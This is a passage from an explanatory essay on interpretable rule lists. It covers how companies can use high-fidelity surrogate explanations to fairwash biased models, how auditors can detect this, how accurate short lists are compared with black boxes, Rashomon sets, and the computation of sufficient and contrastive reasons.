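The Adult result is more worrying, because many people would accept a fidelity of 91 per cent. The ProPublica list's predictions differ from its forest's for about a quarter of the people, which should make an auditor suspicious. Aïvodji and colleagues also ran FairML, which ranks features by their influence on a model's predictions. Being male ranked second in the Adult forest but last in the chosen list. On the ProPublica data, race ranked fifth in the forest and thirteenth in the list.

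A surrogate with high fidelity can still be very misleading in this way. Suppose a black box approves 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. A surrogate that refuses 5 of the approved men and approves 5 of the refused women halves the gap in approval rates, from 20 percentage points to 10. It disagrees with the black box on only 10 of 200 people, so its fidelity is 95 per cent.

Misleading one person is easier still, because the list only has to match one decision. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at people from the disadvantaged group who had received the unfavourable prediction and whose most similar cases showed unequal treatment. There were 2,634 such women in the Adult data and 285 such black defendants in the ProPublica data. For each of them, with β at 0.9, the program found a list that gave the same decision as the forest. Among similar cases, the lists for the women showed no unfairness,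 and the lists for the defendants showed at most half as much as the forest.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, a 2021 follow-up by Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, tested three kinds of surrogate, including rule lists, on four datasets and four kinds of black box. The percentages in its text are for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and not for rule lists. The logistic regression surrogates were less than half as unfair as their black boxes, with fidelities above 92 per cent on the Adult data, 96 on bank marketing, 90 on credit defaults and 81 on the Florida data.

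Testing such a surrogate on people outside the group that complained may not expose it. In the 2019 experiments fidelity fell slightly for outsiders, but the follow-up found similar fidelity and unfairness for new people in most cases. Surrogates could also keep their fidelity when the model changed. One that matched a neural network on 95 per cent of cases matched three other black boxes on 93 to 95 per cent.

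### What an auditor can check

Since we can learn so little from fidelity alone, Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating the range of unfairness among surrogates with similar fidelity. If the range is wide, a company could have chosen a surrogate that made its model look fair.

An auditor can also compare fidelity between groups. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, propose a test that uses the complainants' data, the decisions they received and access to the surrogate. In the example of 200 people, the surrogate approves 90 per cent of the men and all of the women whom the black box approved, as well as 7 per cent of the women and none of the men whom it refused. An honest surrogate's mistakes are more similar across the two groups, so the test flags a surrogate if the difference exceeds a threshold.

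Choosing the threshold is difficult. Shamsabadi and colleagues proved that even a surrogate built honestly from an unfair model will misstate its unfairness to some extent, so a strict threshold risks false accusations, while a loose one misses deliberate manipulation. One black box had an unfairness of 0.214 on the Florida data. A company that knew about the test could present a perfectly fair surrogate of it at a threshold of 0.2, but at 0.1 the fairest surrogate it could present had an unfairness of 0.107. The researchers tested decision trees and logistic regression, so the right thresholds for rule lists are unknown.

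An auditor who has the decisions the complainants received and knows each person's group can also measure the gap in decisions between groups directly, without a surrogate. The fidelity comparison then serves instead as evidence that the company manipulated its explanation.

All of this assumes that the auditor sees real decisions. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, consider a company that answers the auditor's queries with a fairer model than the one its customers face. They prove that an auditor cannot detect the switch from those answers alone, however many queries the auditor sends. Detection becomes possible with a second source that the company does not control, even an imperfect one. In a test on the Adult data, the auditor guessed people's sex from their names with 94 per cent accuracy. By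 cross-checking 127 of 750 queries, the auditor detected the manipulation 70 per cent of the time.

A company could also publish a rule list as its model and run something else. But this is easier to catch than a misleading surrogate, because anyone who has received a decision can work through the list and compare its result with the decision. If the company's data about the person are right, a single mismatch proves that the list is not the model. If the published list were wrong about 10 per cent of decisions, checking 30 decisions chosen at random would reveal at least one mismatch 96 per cent of the time. A company that had presented the same list as a surrogate with 90 per cent fidelity could dismiss those mismatches as expected.

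## How accurate short lists are, and how many equally good ones exist

Rudin argues that a readable list usually does not make many more mistakes than the model it replaces, at least on tables of meaningful features. The standard examples are a list that predicts strokes and one that predicts new criminal charges.

### The stroke list

Letham and colleagues learned the stroke list from the 12,586 patients mentioned earlier, all of whom had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. About 14 per cent of them had a stroke within a year of the diagnosis. Each rule gives the risk of a stroke in that year:

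- paralysis on one side of the body and age over 60: 58.9 per cent
- else a disorder of the brain's blood vessels: 47.8 per cent
- else a transient ischaemic attack, a brief episode that resembles a stroke: 23.8 per cent
- else a blocked or narrowed carotid artery without tissue death: 15.8 per cent
- else an altered state of consciousness and age over 60: 16.0 per cent
- else age 70 or under: 4.6 per cent
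- otherwise: 8.7 per cent

Doctors already had a simple tool for this task, the CHADS2 score. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack.

Letham and colleagues compared the list with CHADS2 by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had a stroke gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The list scored 0.756 and CHADS2 0.721.

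The list had an advantage over CHADS2 because the program learned it from patients in the same records, while CHADS2 was a fixed score developed on other patients. Comparing the list with other models learned from these records is more informative. A random forest scored 0.774, about 0.02 higher than the list, and logistic regression scored 0.767. The list has only seven risk levels and cannot rank two patients who match the same rule. Averaging the predictions of many sampled lists raised the score to 0.775 but gave up readability.

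### The recidivism list

The other list is the Florida list from CORELS, which predicts a new charge within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people in their early twenties with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

Angelino and colleagues tested short rule lists on 6,907 people who had received a COMPAS score in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They split the records into ten parts and, for each part, tested a list learned from the other nine. The lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0 per cent of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. Results varied by about 2 percentage points from one part to another, so the half-point difference is not significant. Eight other learning methods, including random forests, RIPPER and Bayesian lists, did not differ significantly in accuracy either.

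With only age and prior offences as features, CORELS reached a similar accuracy and found the same list in all ten runs. The list predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences and for people under 25 with two or three.

On these records, COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts, was not measurably more accurate than the list, which uses two or three. The list is still not a good predictor, because it is wrong about one person in three. About 46 per cent of the people faced a new charge, so predicting "no" for everyone would be right 54 per cent of the time. The list is about 12 points more accurate than that.

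A better opaque model may also exist. The random forest had the same 13 true-or-false features as CORELS, so the tie suggests that the list made good use of them, but richer data might favour the forest. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, a neural network correctly classified 68.8 per cent of a slightly different selection of the Florida records. The comparison with COMPAS is also limited, because CORELS learned from people in the same county and reducing COMPAS's ten-point score to "yes" or "no" discards some of its information.

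Equal accuracy does not make either tool fair. Both wrongly predicted new charges more often for black defendants than for white ones, and missed new charges more often for white defendants. CORELS never chose a condition about race, even when race was a candidate. Angelino and colleagues suggest that the features it did use may explain this. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

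### Results on other datasets

A tie on one dataset where every method does about equally badly is weak evidence for lists in general. In *Interpretable Decision Sets* (2016), Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec compared Bayesian lists with other models on three larger problems: predicting how defendants behave on bail, whether pupils finish school on time, and which of six illnesses a patient has. The table gives each model's AUC, multiplied by 100, and the number of rules it used to predict the illnesses.

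| Model | Bail | School | Illness | Rules for illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian lists | 67.2 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 11 |
| Interpretable decision sets | 69.8 | 75.1 | 61.2 | 12 |
| CBA | 70.7 | 76.0 | 63.0 | 32 |
| CN2 | 71.0 | 76.4 | 64.8 | 38 |
| Logistic regression | 66.4 | 73.8 | 60.0 | – |
| Random forest | 70.9 | 77.1 | 63.9 | – |

The Bayesian lists were 3.7 to 4.7 points behind the random forests. CBA, which sorts mined rules into a list, came within about a point of the forests on all three problems, and CN2 beat the forests on two. On the illness data, CBA and CN2 each used about three times as many rules as the Bayesian list. The if-then form therefore lowered accuracy only a little here, and most of the Bayesian lists' loss seems to have come from keeping them short.

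The Bayesian list for the illnesses also had no rule for two of the six, both rare blood cancers. An average score can hide such an omission, which would matter a great deal to patients with those cancers. These results may not show the method at its best, because Lakkaraju and colleagues chose its settings for readability as well as accuracy and were proposing a rival method, the decision sets in the table's second row.

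Those results are ten years old. More recently, Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, tested RIPPER with a limit of ten rules on twelve tables. They compared it with random forests and with their own method, which selects a few rules from a large collection of decision trees. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset | Cases | RIPPER | New rule sets | Random forest |
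|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | 3,428 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Bank marketing | 41,188 | 89 | 90 | 90 |
| Dementia | 145,028 | 85 | 87 | 87 |
| Wine quality | 4,899 | 67 | 75 | 77 |
| Telescope signals | 19,020 | 66 | 82 | 84 |
| Average of all twelve | | 80 | 85 | 85 |

RIPPER was within 3 points of the forest on half of the twelve tables, but 18 points behind on the telescope signals. Ten rules chosen by the new method classified 82 per cent of those signals correctly, so a short rule-based model can do much better there, and RIPPER's poor result must come largely from its search and settings. Two details favour the new method. Its rules can overlap, so unlike a list, it needs a way to settle conflicts, and the researchers limited the forest's trees to a depth of seven, which may have reduced the forest's accuracy.

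Antony and colleagues also object that RIPPER's rules covered only 31 per cent of cases on average and left the rest to the default. The low coverage is largely by design, since with two classes RIPPER learns rules only for the rarer one. In the bank data, about 11 per cent of customers are in the rarer class, and RIPPER's rules covered 10 per cent of customers. A customer classified by the default can still be told that no earlier rule applied, but gets no short positive reason for the decision.

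For CORELS, recent evidence is thinner, since the 2025 tests by Xu and colleagues probably cut its searches short.

### Which data suit a short list

Short lists do best on tables where a few features carry most of the information and mean something to the reader. One large example is the dementia table, whose features are results from standard tests of memory, attention and language. RIPPER came within 2 points of the forest on this table.

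CORELS has also been applied to records of police stops in New York. On one set of records, it produced a list that predicted a search would find a weapon if the stop was on transit-authority property or the officer had reported a suspicious bulge or object, and would not find one otherwise. On a larger set of 325,800 searches, its lists selected well under a quarter of the searches, including at least 40 per cent of those that had found a weapon. An earlier points-based rule for officers had to select over 30 per cent of the searches to find a share of weapons comparable to that found by the best of these lists.

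Lists do badly when the answer depends on many weak signals. Suppose a lender has 15 independent yes-or-no signals about each applicant, and each matches the right decision 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 is right 79 per cent of the time. A list that tests only three signals can be right at most 65 per cent of the time, and one that tests five, 68 per cent. A list could reproduce the full vote with a rule for each group of eight signals that checks whether all eight are "yes", but that would take 6,435 rules, whereas logistic regression needs only one weight per signal.

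Images are harder still, because a reader can learn almost nothing about a picture from a single pixel. A rule such as "if pixel 4,017 is dark, predict kingfisher" would be neither accurate nor meaningful. In free text, a rule can test whether a word appears, which is often enough to identify the topic, but tone and argument depend on combinations of many words.

One remedy is to have another model turn the raw data into meaningful features first. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* describes a test with 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Neural networks estimated 112 facts about each bird, such as whether its bill was black, and a decision tree predicted the species from those facts. A reader can follow the tree, but not the networks that estimated the bill's colour. If a network gets the colour wrong, the tree's path describes the bird incorrectly, even if the predicted species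 is right.

### Passing hard cases to another model

The bird tree could either classify a photograph itself or pass it to a separate neural network that worked directly from the pixels. When the tree classified 57 per cent of the photographs and the network classified the rest, the combination was as accurate as a standard model that applies a small neural network to the same kind of facts the tree uses.

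Rule lists can work in the same way, with some rules giving a prediction and others sending the case to a black box. The share of cases that the readable part decides is usually called its coverage, a different use of the word from a single rule's coverage. Training minimises

error + λ × share of cases passed on,

where λ is now the price of passing on a case. For each group of cases, the program compares the rule's error rate with the black box's error rate plus λ, and passes the group on if the black box still comes out lower.

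In the loan list, rule 3 is wrong for 40 per cent of the applicants it decides. Suppose a black box would be wrong for 15 per cent of them and λ is 0.2. The penalty for passing them on is then 0.35, which is less than 0.40, so the program passes them on. The other rules still decide their cases, because they are wrong at most 20 per cent of the time and the penalty for passing cases on would be at least 0.2 even if the black box were perfect. The readable part decides 170 of the 200 applications, and overall accuracy rises from 84 to about 88 per cent. The 30 applicants in new jobs no longer get a reason for their decisions.

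The trade can be steep. On a table of 4,601 emails, a black box alone identified spam with 94.7 per cent accuracy. Hybrids with a decision tree gave these results:

| Share the tree decided | Accuracy of the whole |
|---|---|
| 31% | 93.6% |
| 54% | 90.9% |
| 80% | 83.0% |

In this test the researchers had split every numerical feature at its median, which discards a lot of information. When they kept the original numbers in another test on the same emails, rule lists of this kind averaged 94.8 per cent accuracy over the whole range of coverage, although cross-validation chose the number of rules and nothing required the lists to be short. A steep loss of accuracy may therefore result from badly prepared features as well as from a pattern too complicated for rules.

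### Why an accurate short list is often there to find

One possible general explanation for the ties on the Florida data is a large Rashomon set. This set contains all models of a given class whose performance is within a small margin of the best. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large enough, some of its models are likely to be simple.

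The argument can be pictured geometrically, with each model as a point and models that make similar predictions close together. Suppose that every model, however complicated, has a simple one within a distance d. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius d, the simple model nearest the ball's centre is also in the set, so it is nearly as good as the best model of any kind.

The set does not need to be a large share of all possible models. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which even a margin of 5 percentage points admitted only about 10⁻³⁷ per cent of the models considered. Simple models picked at random would almost certainly fall outside a set that small, so the argument depends on simple models being spread widely enough that one lies close to any good complicated model.

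Noise makes the set larger. Suppose that chance reverses a share q of the classes in the data. A model that would otherwise be wrong on a share e of cases then has a measured error of

q + (1 − 2q)e.

If a complicated model has e = 0.02 and a short list has e = 0.08, their errors differ by 6 percentage points without noise. When q is 0.3, their errors are 30.8 and 33.2 per cent, a gap of only 2.4 points, so a margin of 3 points would now include the short list. The Florida data are noisy in roughly this sense, because whether a person faces a new charge depends on many events that no court record contains.

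*Falling Trees* cites proofs by Semenova and colleagues that, for noisy tabular data, there are simple models about as accurate as complex ones. The argument is much weaker for photographs of birds, because the species labels contain little noise that could hide a simple model's mistakes.

### Counting the near-optimal lists

For short lists, a computer can find the whole Rashomon set. Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, adapted CORELS to do this. Their program first runs CORELS to find the best list, then adds the chosen margin to its error to get a fixed limit. It builds lists one rule at a time and does the following at each step:

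- It completes the current prefix with each possible default and records the list if its error is within the limit.
- It extends the prefix with every unused antecedent and every class.
- It abandons an extension if the mistakes of its rules alone already exceed the limit.
- It keeps only one order of neighbouring rules that predict the same class.

CORELS can discard a prefix as soon as it cannot beat the best list found so far. The new program has to keep every prefix that might still finish within the limit, so it discards fewer. If the best loan list has 32 errors and the margin is 3 percentage points, the limit is 38 errors. The list with only rule 1 and the default makes exactly 38 errors, so it belongs to the set.

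Mata and colleagues ran the program on the Florida data with 64 candidate antecedents and at most two rules above the default. With a margin of 15 percentage points, it found 23,354 lists in about 18 minutes. An earlier method, which repeatedly ran CORELS with some antecedents removed, found 40 lists in 100 minutes.

The figure of 23,354 reflects a loose margin. About 33,000 lists were possible under these limits, and most of them came within 15 points of the best. At 10 points the count falls to 11,446, which still includes a list that always predicts "no". Many of the lists also behave alike, since Mata and colleagues found that the good ones fell into a few clusters. Even so, 5,679 lists with different texts came within 9 points of the best and did better than always predicting "no".

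### Choosing among nearly equal lists

If many lists do about equally well, the one on display is partly an arbitrary choice. Mata and colleagues give two lists that predict new charges with similar accuracy:

- List A predicts a new charge for people with a juvenile felony whose current charge is also a felony, and for people with more than three prior offences and no juvenile misdemeanours. It is right 62.5 per cent of the time.
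- List B predicts a new charge for men with any juvenile crime, and for people aged 18 to 20 with no prior offences. It is right 60.9 per cent of the time.

Lists A and B give different predictions for 32.5 per cent of people. The question is yes-or-no, so exactly one list is right in each of these cases. List A is the correct one for about 17 per cent of all people and list B for about 15 per cent. Their overall accuracy is close because these shares are nearly equal.

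Disagreement is common even among lists much closer to the best one. Among lists within one percentage point of the best, one gave a different prediction from it for 11 per cent of people. For 29 per cent of people, at least one list disagreed with the best one. Those whom another list would have favoured could reasonably ask why the court should not use that list, since it is almost as accurate.

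In seven of the ten CORELS runs by Angelino and colleagues, the list was much like the one described above. In the other three, it had an extra rule that predicted a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. The prediction for a 24-year-old with two prior offences therefore depended on which tenth of the records the researchers had set aside. Most of the rules stayed the same from run to run, so the best list was fairly stable with this penalty. It was less stable with smaller penalties, which allow longer lists.

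The list a court uses still determines its decisions, whatever alternatives exist. The arbitrary choice among lists matters when someone treats the chosen list as a finding about the world, for example by concluding that juvenile crime drives reoffending because list B mentions it. It also matters when someone has to justify using that list on a particular person.

Heile and colleagues regard the variety as an advantage, because users often cannot specify everything they want before they see a model. Once a program has found the whole set, users can search it for the fairest model, or for one that relies on certain features or agrees with what they know about causes. A doctor might reject a list that treats asthma as a sign of low risk and choose another of similar accuracy. *Falling Trees* adds that when a program returns one model at a time, experts have to criticise that model, wait for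 a new one and start again.

The computation needed to find the whole set of near-optimal lists grows quickly as lists get longer. Heile and colleagues' program, PRAXIS, approximates the equivalent set for decision trees, and one variant provably finds every near-optimal list with one condition per rule, up to a chosen length.

The freedom to choose among accurate lists has limits. Using the Florida data, Mata and colleagues measured the difference between racial groups in the share of people predicted to face a new charge. Among lists within one percentage point of the best accuracy, the smallest difference was about 0.10. To reduce it to 0.02, they had to accept lists up to 7 points less accurate than the best, which would lose most of the best list's 10-point advantage over always predicting "no".

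A developer can also use this freedom to pick the list that looks best to outsiders. But if the developer publishes the candidates, the margin and the reason for the choice, anyone with the data can recompute the set and see which lists the developer rejected.

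## Whether the rule that fires is the reason for the prediction

Suppose an applicant has no missed payments, an income of 50,000, a debt of 5,000 and three years in the same job. Rule 2 of the loan list fires, so the prediction is "grant". The rule's antecedent, that the applicant has a good income and little debt, is the obvious explanation, but it does not guarantee a loan. Someone with the same income and debt but three missed payments would match rule 1 first and get "refuse".

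Rudin's argument that a short list needs no separate explanation assumes that a reader can see why the list made a prediction. Some logicians and computer scientists have tested that assumption by defining exactly what counts as a reason and asking whether a person could find one by reading the list.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values in a given case guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set must also be irreducible, meaning that it loses this guarantee if any feature is left out. Most papers call it an "abductive explanation". In symbols, a set S of features guarantees the prediction of a list L for a case v if

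L(x) = L(v) for every possible case x that has the same values as v on all the features in S.

S is a sufficient reason if no smaller set inside it does the same.

For the applicant above, the clean payment record, income and debt are together a sufficient reason for the prediction, because the payment record stops rule 1 from firing and the income and debt make rule 2 fire. All three are necessary. Without the payment record, rule 1 could fire. Without the income or the debt, rule 2 could fail to fire, and rule 3 would then result in a refusal if the job were new.

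The clean payment record and three years in the job are also a sufficient reason, and a shorter one. The record keeps rule 1 from firing, and the three years keep rule 3 from firing. Whether rule 2 fires makes no difference, because rule 2 and the default both grant the loan. This reason leaves out income and debt, the only features in rule 2. A reader who stops at the rule that fired will miss this reason, because it depends on the rules further down.

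A contrastive reason is an irreducible set of features whose values could be changed so as to change the prediction. This applicant has three:

- missed payments
- income and job length
- debt and job length

A new job alone would not lead to a refusal, since rule 2 would still grant the loan.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, use a connection between sufficient and contrastive reasons. Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. Otherwise, changing the features in the contrastive reason could change the prediction while the sufficient reason stayed fixed, which is impossible because a sufficient reason guarantees the prediction. The sufficient reasons are exactly the irreducible sets of features that share a feature with every contrastive reason, so a program that has found all the reasons of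 one kind can work out the other kind.

Contrastive reasons matter most to people who have been refused. Suppose an applicant has three missed payments, an income of 30,000, a debt of 2,000 and six months in their job. Rule 1 fires because of the missed payments, but clearing them up would not be enough to get the loan, because rule 3 would then refuse it. The applicant also needs either a higher income or more time in the job.

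The Florida list has similar cases. For a 19-year-old man with five prior offences, the rule about males aged 18 to 20 fires. But his prior offences are a sufficient reason on their own, because a later rule predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three.

These definitions cover every possible combination of values, including some that may never occur. If the lender turned away everyone with two or more missed payments before using the list, rule 1 could never fire, and income and debt would be a sufficient reason after all. Siala and colleagues allow for this by adding background knowledge to the definition, for example that an unemployed person cannot have a salary above 50,000. This can make reasons shorter, but someone has to supply the knowledge.

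### The same predictions from different rules

Written as general statements, the loan list has only five sufficient reasons:

| Prediction | Facts that guarantee it |
|---|---|
| Grant | Fewer than 2 missed payments, income at least 40,000, debt under 10,000 |
| Grant | Fewer than 2 missed payments, at least a year in the job |
| Refuse | 2 or more missed payments |
| Refuse | Under a year in the job, income under 40,000 |
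| Refuse | Under a year in the job, debt at least 10,000 |

Every possible applicant matches at least one row, and nobody matches both a "grant" row and a "refuse" row.

The table depends only on the list's predictions, while the rule that fires depends on how the list is written. In the rewritten version of the loan list, which has only "refuse" rules above the default, the applicant with three years in the job gets the loan by default. The same applicant's path tests missed payments, income and debt in the six-leaf decision tree, but missed payments and job length in the five-leaf tree. All four models make identical predictions, so it would be strange to say that the applicant got the loan for a different reason in each.

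It is still useful to know which rule fired, because Rule 2 was right more often than the default, and a clean record and an old job don't tell us whether Rule 2 or the default decided the case. If each rule gave a different probability, as in a Bayesian Rule List, a sufficient reason would have to guarantee that this particular rule fires. For this applicant, only the facts about missed payments, income and debt together would do that.

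### Why finding a reason can be hard

The loan list has four true-or-false conditions, so a person can find all the reasons by checking at most 16 combinations. Each extra condition can double that number. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that, for rule lists in general, no algorithm can find even one sufficient reason in polynomial time unless P = NP. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the list's size. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

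The proof relies on the fact that a rule list can encode a logical formula. Take

(a or b) and (not a or c).

Each bracket is called a clause, and it is false only when both of its parts are false. Turning each clause into a rule that fires when the clause is false gives this list:

- if not a and not b, refuse
- else if a and not c, refuse
- else grant

The list predicts "grant" exactly when both clauses are true, so deciding whether it ever predicts "grant" means deciding whether any values of a, b and c make the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Its solutions are quick to check, and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

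Ignatiev and Marques-Silva get from here to sufficient reasons through a related problem about formulas, but there is a shorter argument. Take a case that the list refuses, such as one where a, b and c are all false. If no values make the formula true, the list refuses every case, so no fact about this one is needed to guarantee the refusal, and the only sufficient reason is the empty set. If some values do make the formula true, the list grants at least one case, so every sufficient reason for a refusal must contain at least one feature. A fast method for finding one sufficient reason would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, because we could check whether its answer was empty.

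In this example, the method would return either "a and b" or "b and c", so the formula can be true. With the two clauses "a" and "not a", the rules would be "if not a, refuse; else if a, refuse; else grant". The default can never fire, so the method would return the empty set.

Decision trees do not have this difficulty. To test whether some features guarantee a prediction, a program removes the branches that contradict their values and checks whether all the remaining leaves give that prediction. Suppose an applicant has no missed payments, a good income, little debt and a new job. In the five-leaf tree, the path for this applicant tests all four features. If the job length can vary, every leaf the applicant can reach still predicts "grant", so the program drops that feature. Dropping any of the other three would make a "refuse" leaf reachable, so the program keeps them. Izza, Ignatiev and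 Marques-Silva prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that a path can be arbitrarily longer than the reason it contains, but their polynomial-time algorithms remove the unneeded features almost instantly.

In a list, the way one rule fails affects which other rules fire, so a program may have to try many combinations to determine whether a lower rule can ever fire.

In the same list of three rules, a refusal can become a grant only if the formula can be true, which can be hard to determine. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev proved in 2023, using a somewhat larger construction, that deciding whether a list's prediction can be changed is NP-complete. They conclude that it is unrealistic to expect people to answer "why not?" questions about rule lists by hand.

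A lender can usually tell easily whether a refused applicant could get a loan if some of their features were different. If the list has ever granted anyone a loan, the applicant would get one by matching that person on every feature where they differ. But that might mean changing ten features when two would be enough, and finding the smallest set of changes is also NP-hard.

### Which lists are easy to explain

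Hardness results describe the worst case as lists grow without limit. Ordyniak and colleagues study which properties of a list cause the difficulty, and the table summarises their results for single models. "Hard" means that if any method were always fast, P would equal NP.

| Model | Sufficient reason | Contrastive reason |
|---|---|---|
| List with rules of at most three conditions | Hard | Hard |
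| List with short rules, when looking only for short reasons | Hard | Manageable |
| List with few rules | Manageable, even for the shortest reason | Manageable, even for the shortest reason |
| Decision tree | Fast, but finding the shortest is hard | Fast, even for the shortest reason |

"Manageable" here loosely means fixed-parameter tractable. For lists with few rules, this means the running time may grow very rapidly with the number of rules, but grows only polynomially with everything else, including the number of features. Limiting the length of each rule does not help in the same way, because a list with enough rules can encode hard formulas using only three conditions per rule.

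The method for finding contrastive reasons takes each rule that gives the desired prediction and finds what would have to change in the case for that rule to match. If an earlier rule still catches the case, the method tries each way of making that rule fail, and continues until the target rule fires or the number of changes exceeds the limit.

The applicant with three missed payments, a low income and a new job could get the loan in two ways. Under rule 2, the applicant would need a higher income and fewer missed payments, because rule 1 would still fire if only the income changed. Under the default, the applicant would need fewer missed payments to avoid rule 1 and a longer time in the job to avoid rule 3. These are the two contrastive reasons given earlier.

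If each rule has at most *a* conditions and the search can make at most *k* changes, it makes at most about *aᵏ* attempts for each target rule. This limit is about 8 for two conditions and three changes, and about a million for ten conditions and six changes.

A short list also limits how long a sufficient reason can be. The conditions of the firing rule and one failed condition from each earlier rule together guarantee the prediction. If a list has five rules above the default, each with at most two conditions, a sufficient reason never needs more than six features.

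### Finding every reason with a solver

NP-hard problems are often easy in practice, because real examples rarely resemble the worst case. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used a SAT solver to test whether this holds for rule lists. They divided each of 72 public datasets into five parts and trained a CN2 list on every combination of four parts. This gave 360 lists, each with 6 to 2,055 rules and up to 6,754 conditions.

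Their program tried to find every sufficient and contrastive reason for every case in each dataset. It repeatedly guesses a small set of features that might be a sufficient reason, and the solver looks for a counterexample. For the applicant with three years in the job, the search could go as follows:

1. The program starts with the empty set. The solver finds that missed payments alone can change the prediction, which is a contrastive reason.
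2. Every sufficient reason must now include missed payments, so the program tries that feature alone. The solver finds a counterexample with a low income and a new job, which gives the contrastive reason "income and job length".
3. The program tries missed payments and job length. There is no counterexample, so it records a sufficient reason.
4. It tries missed payments and income. The solver finds a counterexample with a high debt and a new job, which gives "debt and job length".
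5. The only remaining candidate is missed payments, income and debt. There is no counterexample, so the program records it and stops.

The program found all the reasons for all 360 lists on a laptop within the 30-minute limit for each list, including lists whose logical formulas had millions of clauses.

Most cases had a single sufficient reason and several contrastive ones. The contrastive reasons were short, averaging no more than 2.8 features on any dataset. The average length of the sufficient reasons ranged from 1 to 15.8 features across datasets. A reason with about 16 features may be too long for anyone to take in, even if none of the features is redundant. For lists with sufficient reasons that long, a person is likely to learn more from a contrastive reason, which gives the two or three changes that would reverse the prediction.

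### How much can be left out of a reason read by hand

A reason can be correct without being irreducible. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe a simple procedure for finding a correct reason. The reader takes all the conditions of the rule that fired, then adds the first failed condition of each earlier rule with a different prediction. The result always guarantees the prediction, but it may include unnecessary features.

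A 2023 study by the same researchers measured how many features in a hand-read reason are unnecessary, again using CN2 lists and a solver. The solver removed features from each reason until every remaining feature was needed. In the worst dataset, the share removed averaged about half across all cases. Many of the other datasets contained some cases whose hand-read reasons had no unnecessary features. The worst averages for decision trees were higher, at about 60 per cent for one learning program and more for another.

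As described, the measurement may also overstate the problem. The reader in the experiment adds a failed condition from *every* earlier rule, including rules that make the same prediction. The applicant from the first section had no missed payments, an income of 30,000, a debt of 2,000 and a job of six months, and rule 3 refuses the loan. The reader would give the reason as the new job, the low income and the absence of missed payments. The absence of missed payments is redundant, because missed payments would also have led to a refusal. A reader who skipped rule 1 for that reason would get "new job and low income", which is irreducible.

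The example also shows why redundancy can matter. It would be odd to tell someone that they were refused partly because they had never missed a payment. Redundant facts do less harm when explaining an approval. "You have a clean record, a good income, little debt and a steady job" is longer than necessary but would not puzzle anyone.

Skipping the rules with the same prediction does not remove all redundancy, because whether a condition is needed also depends on later rules. For the applicant with three years in the job, the procedure gives missed payments, income and debt. None of the three can be dropped, but the procedure misses the shorter reason. In an example by Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, a failed condition that rules out an earlier rule also rules out a later one, which makes one of the firing rule's own conditions unnecessary.

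They conjecture that, for any fixed method of finding reasons by hand, someone could construct a rule list on which it gives redundant reasons. The conjecture can hold only for reasonably quick methods, because a reader with enough time could check every combination of values. Doing so by hand is tedious but possible with four conditions, and not feasible with forty.

### When the firing rule is enough

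In some models, the antecedent of the firing rule is a sufficient reason for the prediction. Siala and colleagues worked out when this happens in rule sets. The antecedent guarantees the prediction if no rule with a different prediction can apply to the same case. It is also irreducible if no two rules in the set overlap in this way and the firing rule has no redundant conditions, at least when each condition tests for an exact value.

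A condition counts as redundant if deleting it would leave the rule set's predictions unchanged. This happens when the rule's other conditions imply it, as "income at least 40,000" implies "income at least 30,000". It also happens when other rules with the same prediction cover all the extra cases the rule would match without it.

Redundant conditions were rare in the rule sets tested, appearing in at most 14 of the 127 sets from Orange and at most 26 of the 180 from Boomer. The problem with these sets was that their rules often conflicted. Paths in a decision tree never overlap, but at least 175 of 196 classification trees from scikit-learn contained redundant conditions, and in those trees about a third of all conditions were redundant because of other paths.

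A two-class RIPPER list does quite well by this standard, because every antecedent above the default guarantees the prediction on its own. The default has no antecedent, so a reason for its prediction must include enough facts to make every rule fail. In the ten-warning-sign example, any one sign is a sufficient reason for refusal, but a sufficient reason for approval must include the absence of all ten. Defaults often decide most cases, so many people may need these longer reasons.

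### Models designed to have short reasons

Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, use this imbalance as an argument against rule lists. They call a family of models interpretable only if there is a fixed number k such that every prediction of every model in the family has a sufficient reason with at most k features. They treat the difficulty of finding those reasons as a separate question. Rule lists do not meet this definition, because explaining an approval takes n facts when the list has n warning signs. Decision trees of limited depth do meet it, because no path is longer than the depth limit.

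The definition mentions only sufficient reasons because short sufficient reasons guarantee short contrastive ones, but the reverse is not true. Suppose a lender grants a loan whenever an even number of n yes-or-no facts are true. Changing any one fact reverses the decision, so every contrastive reason contains just one fact, but a sufficient reason must include all n.

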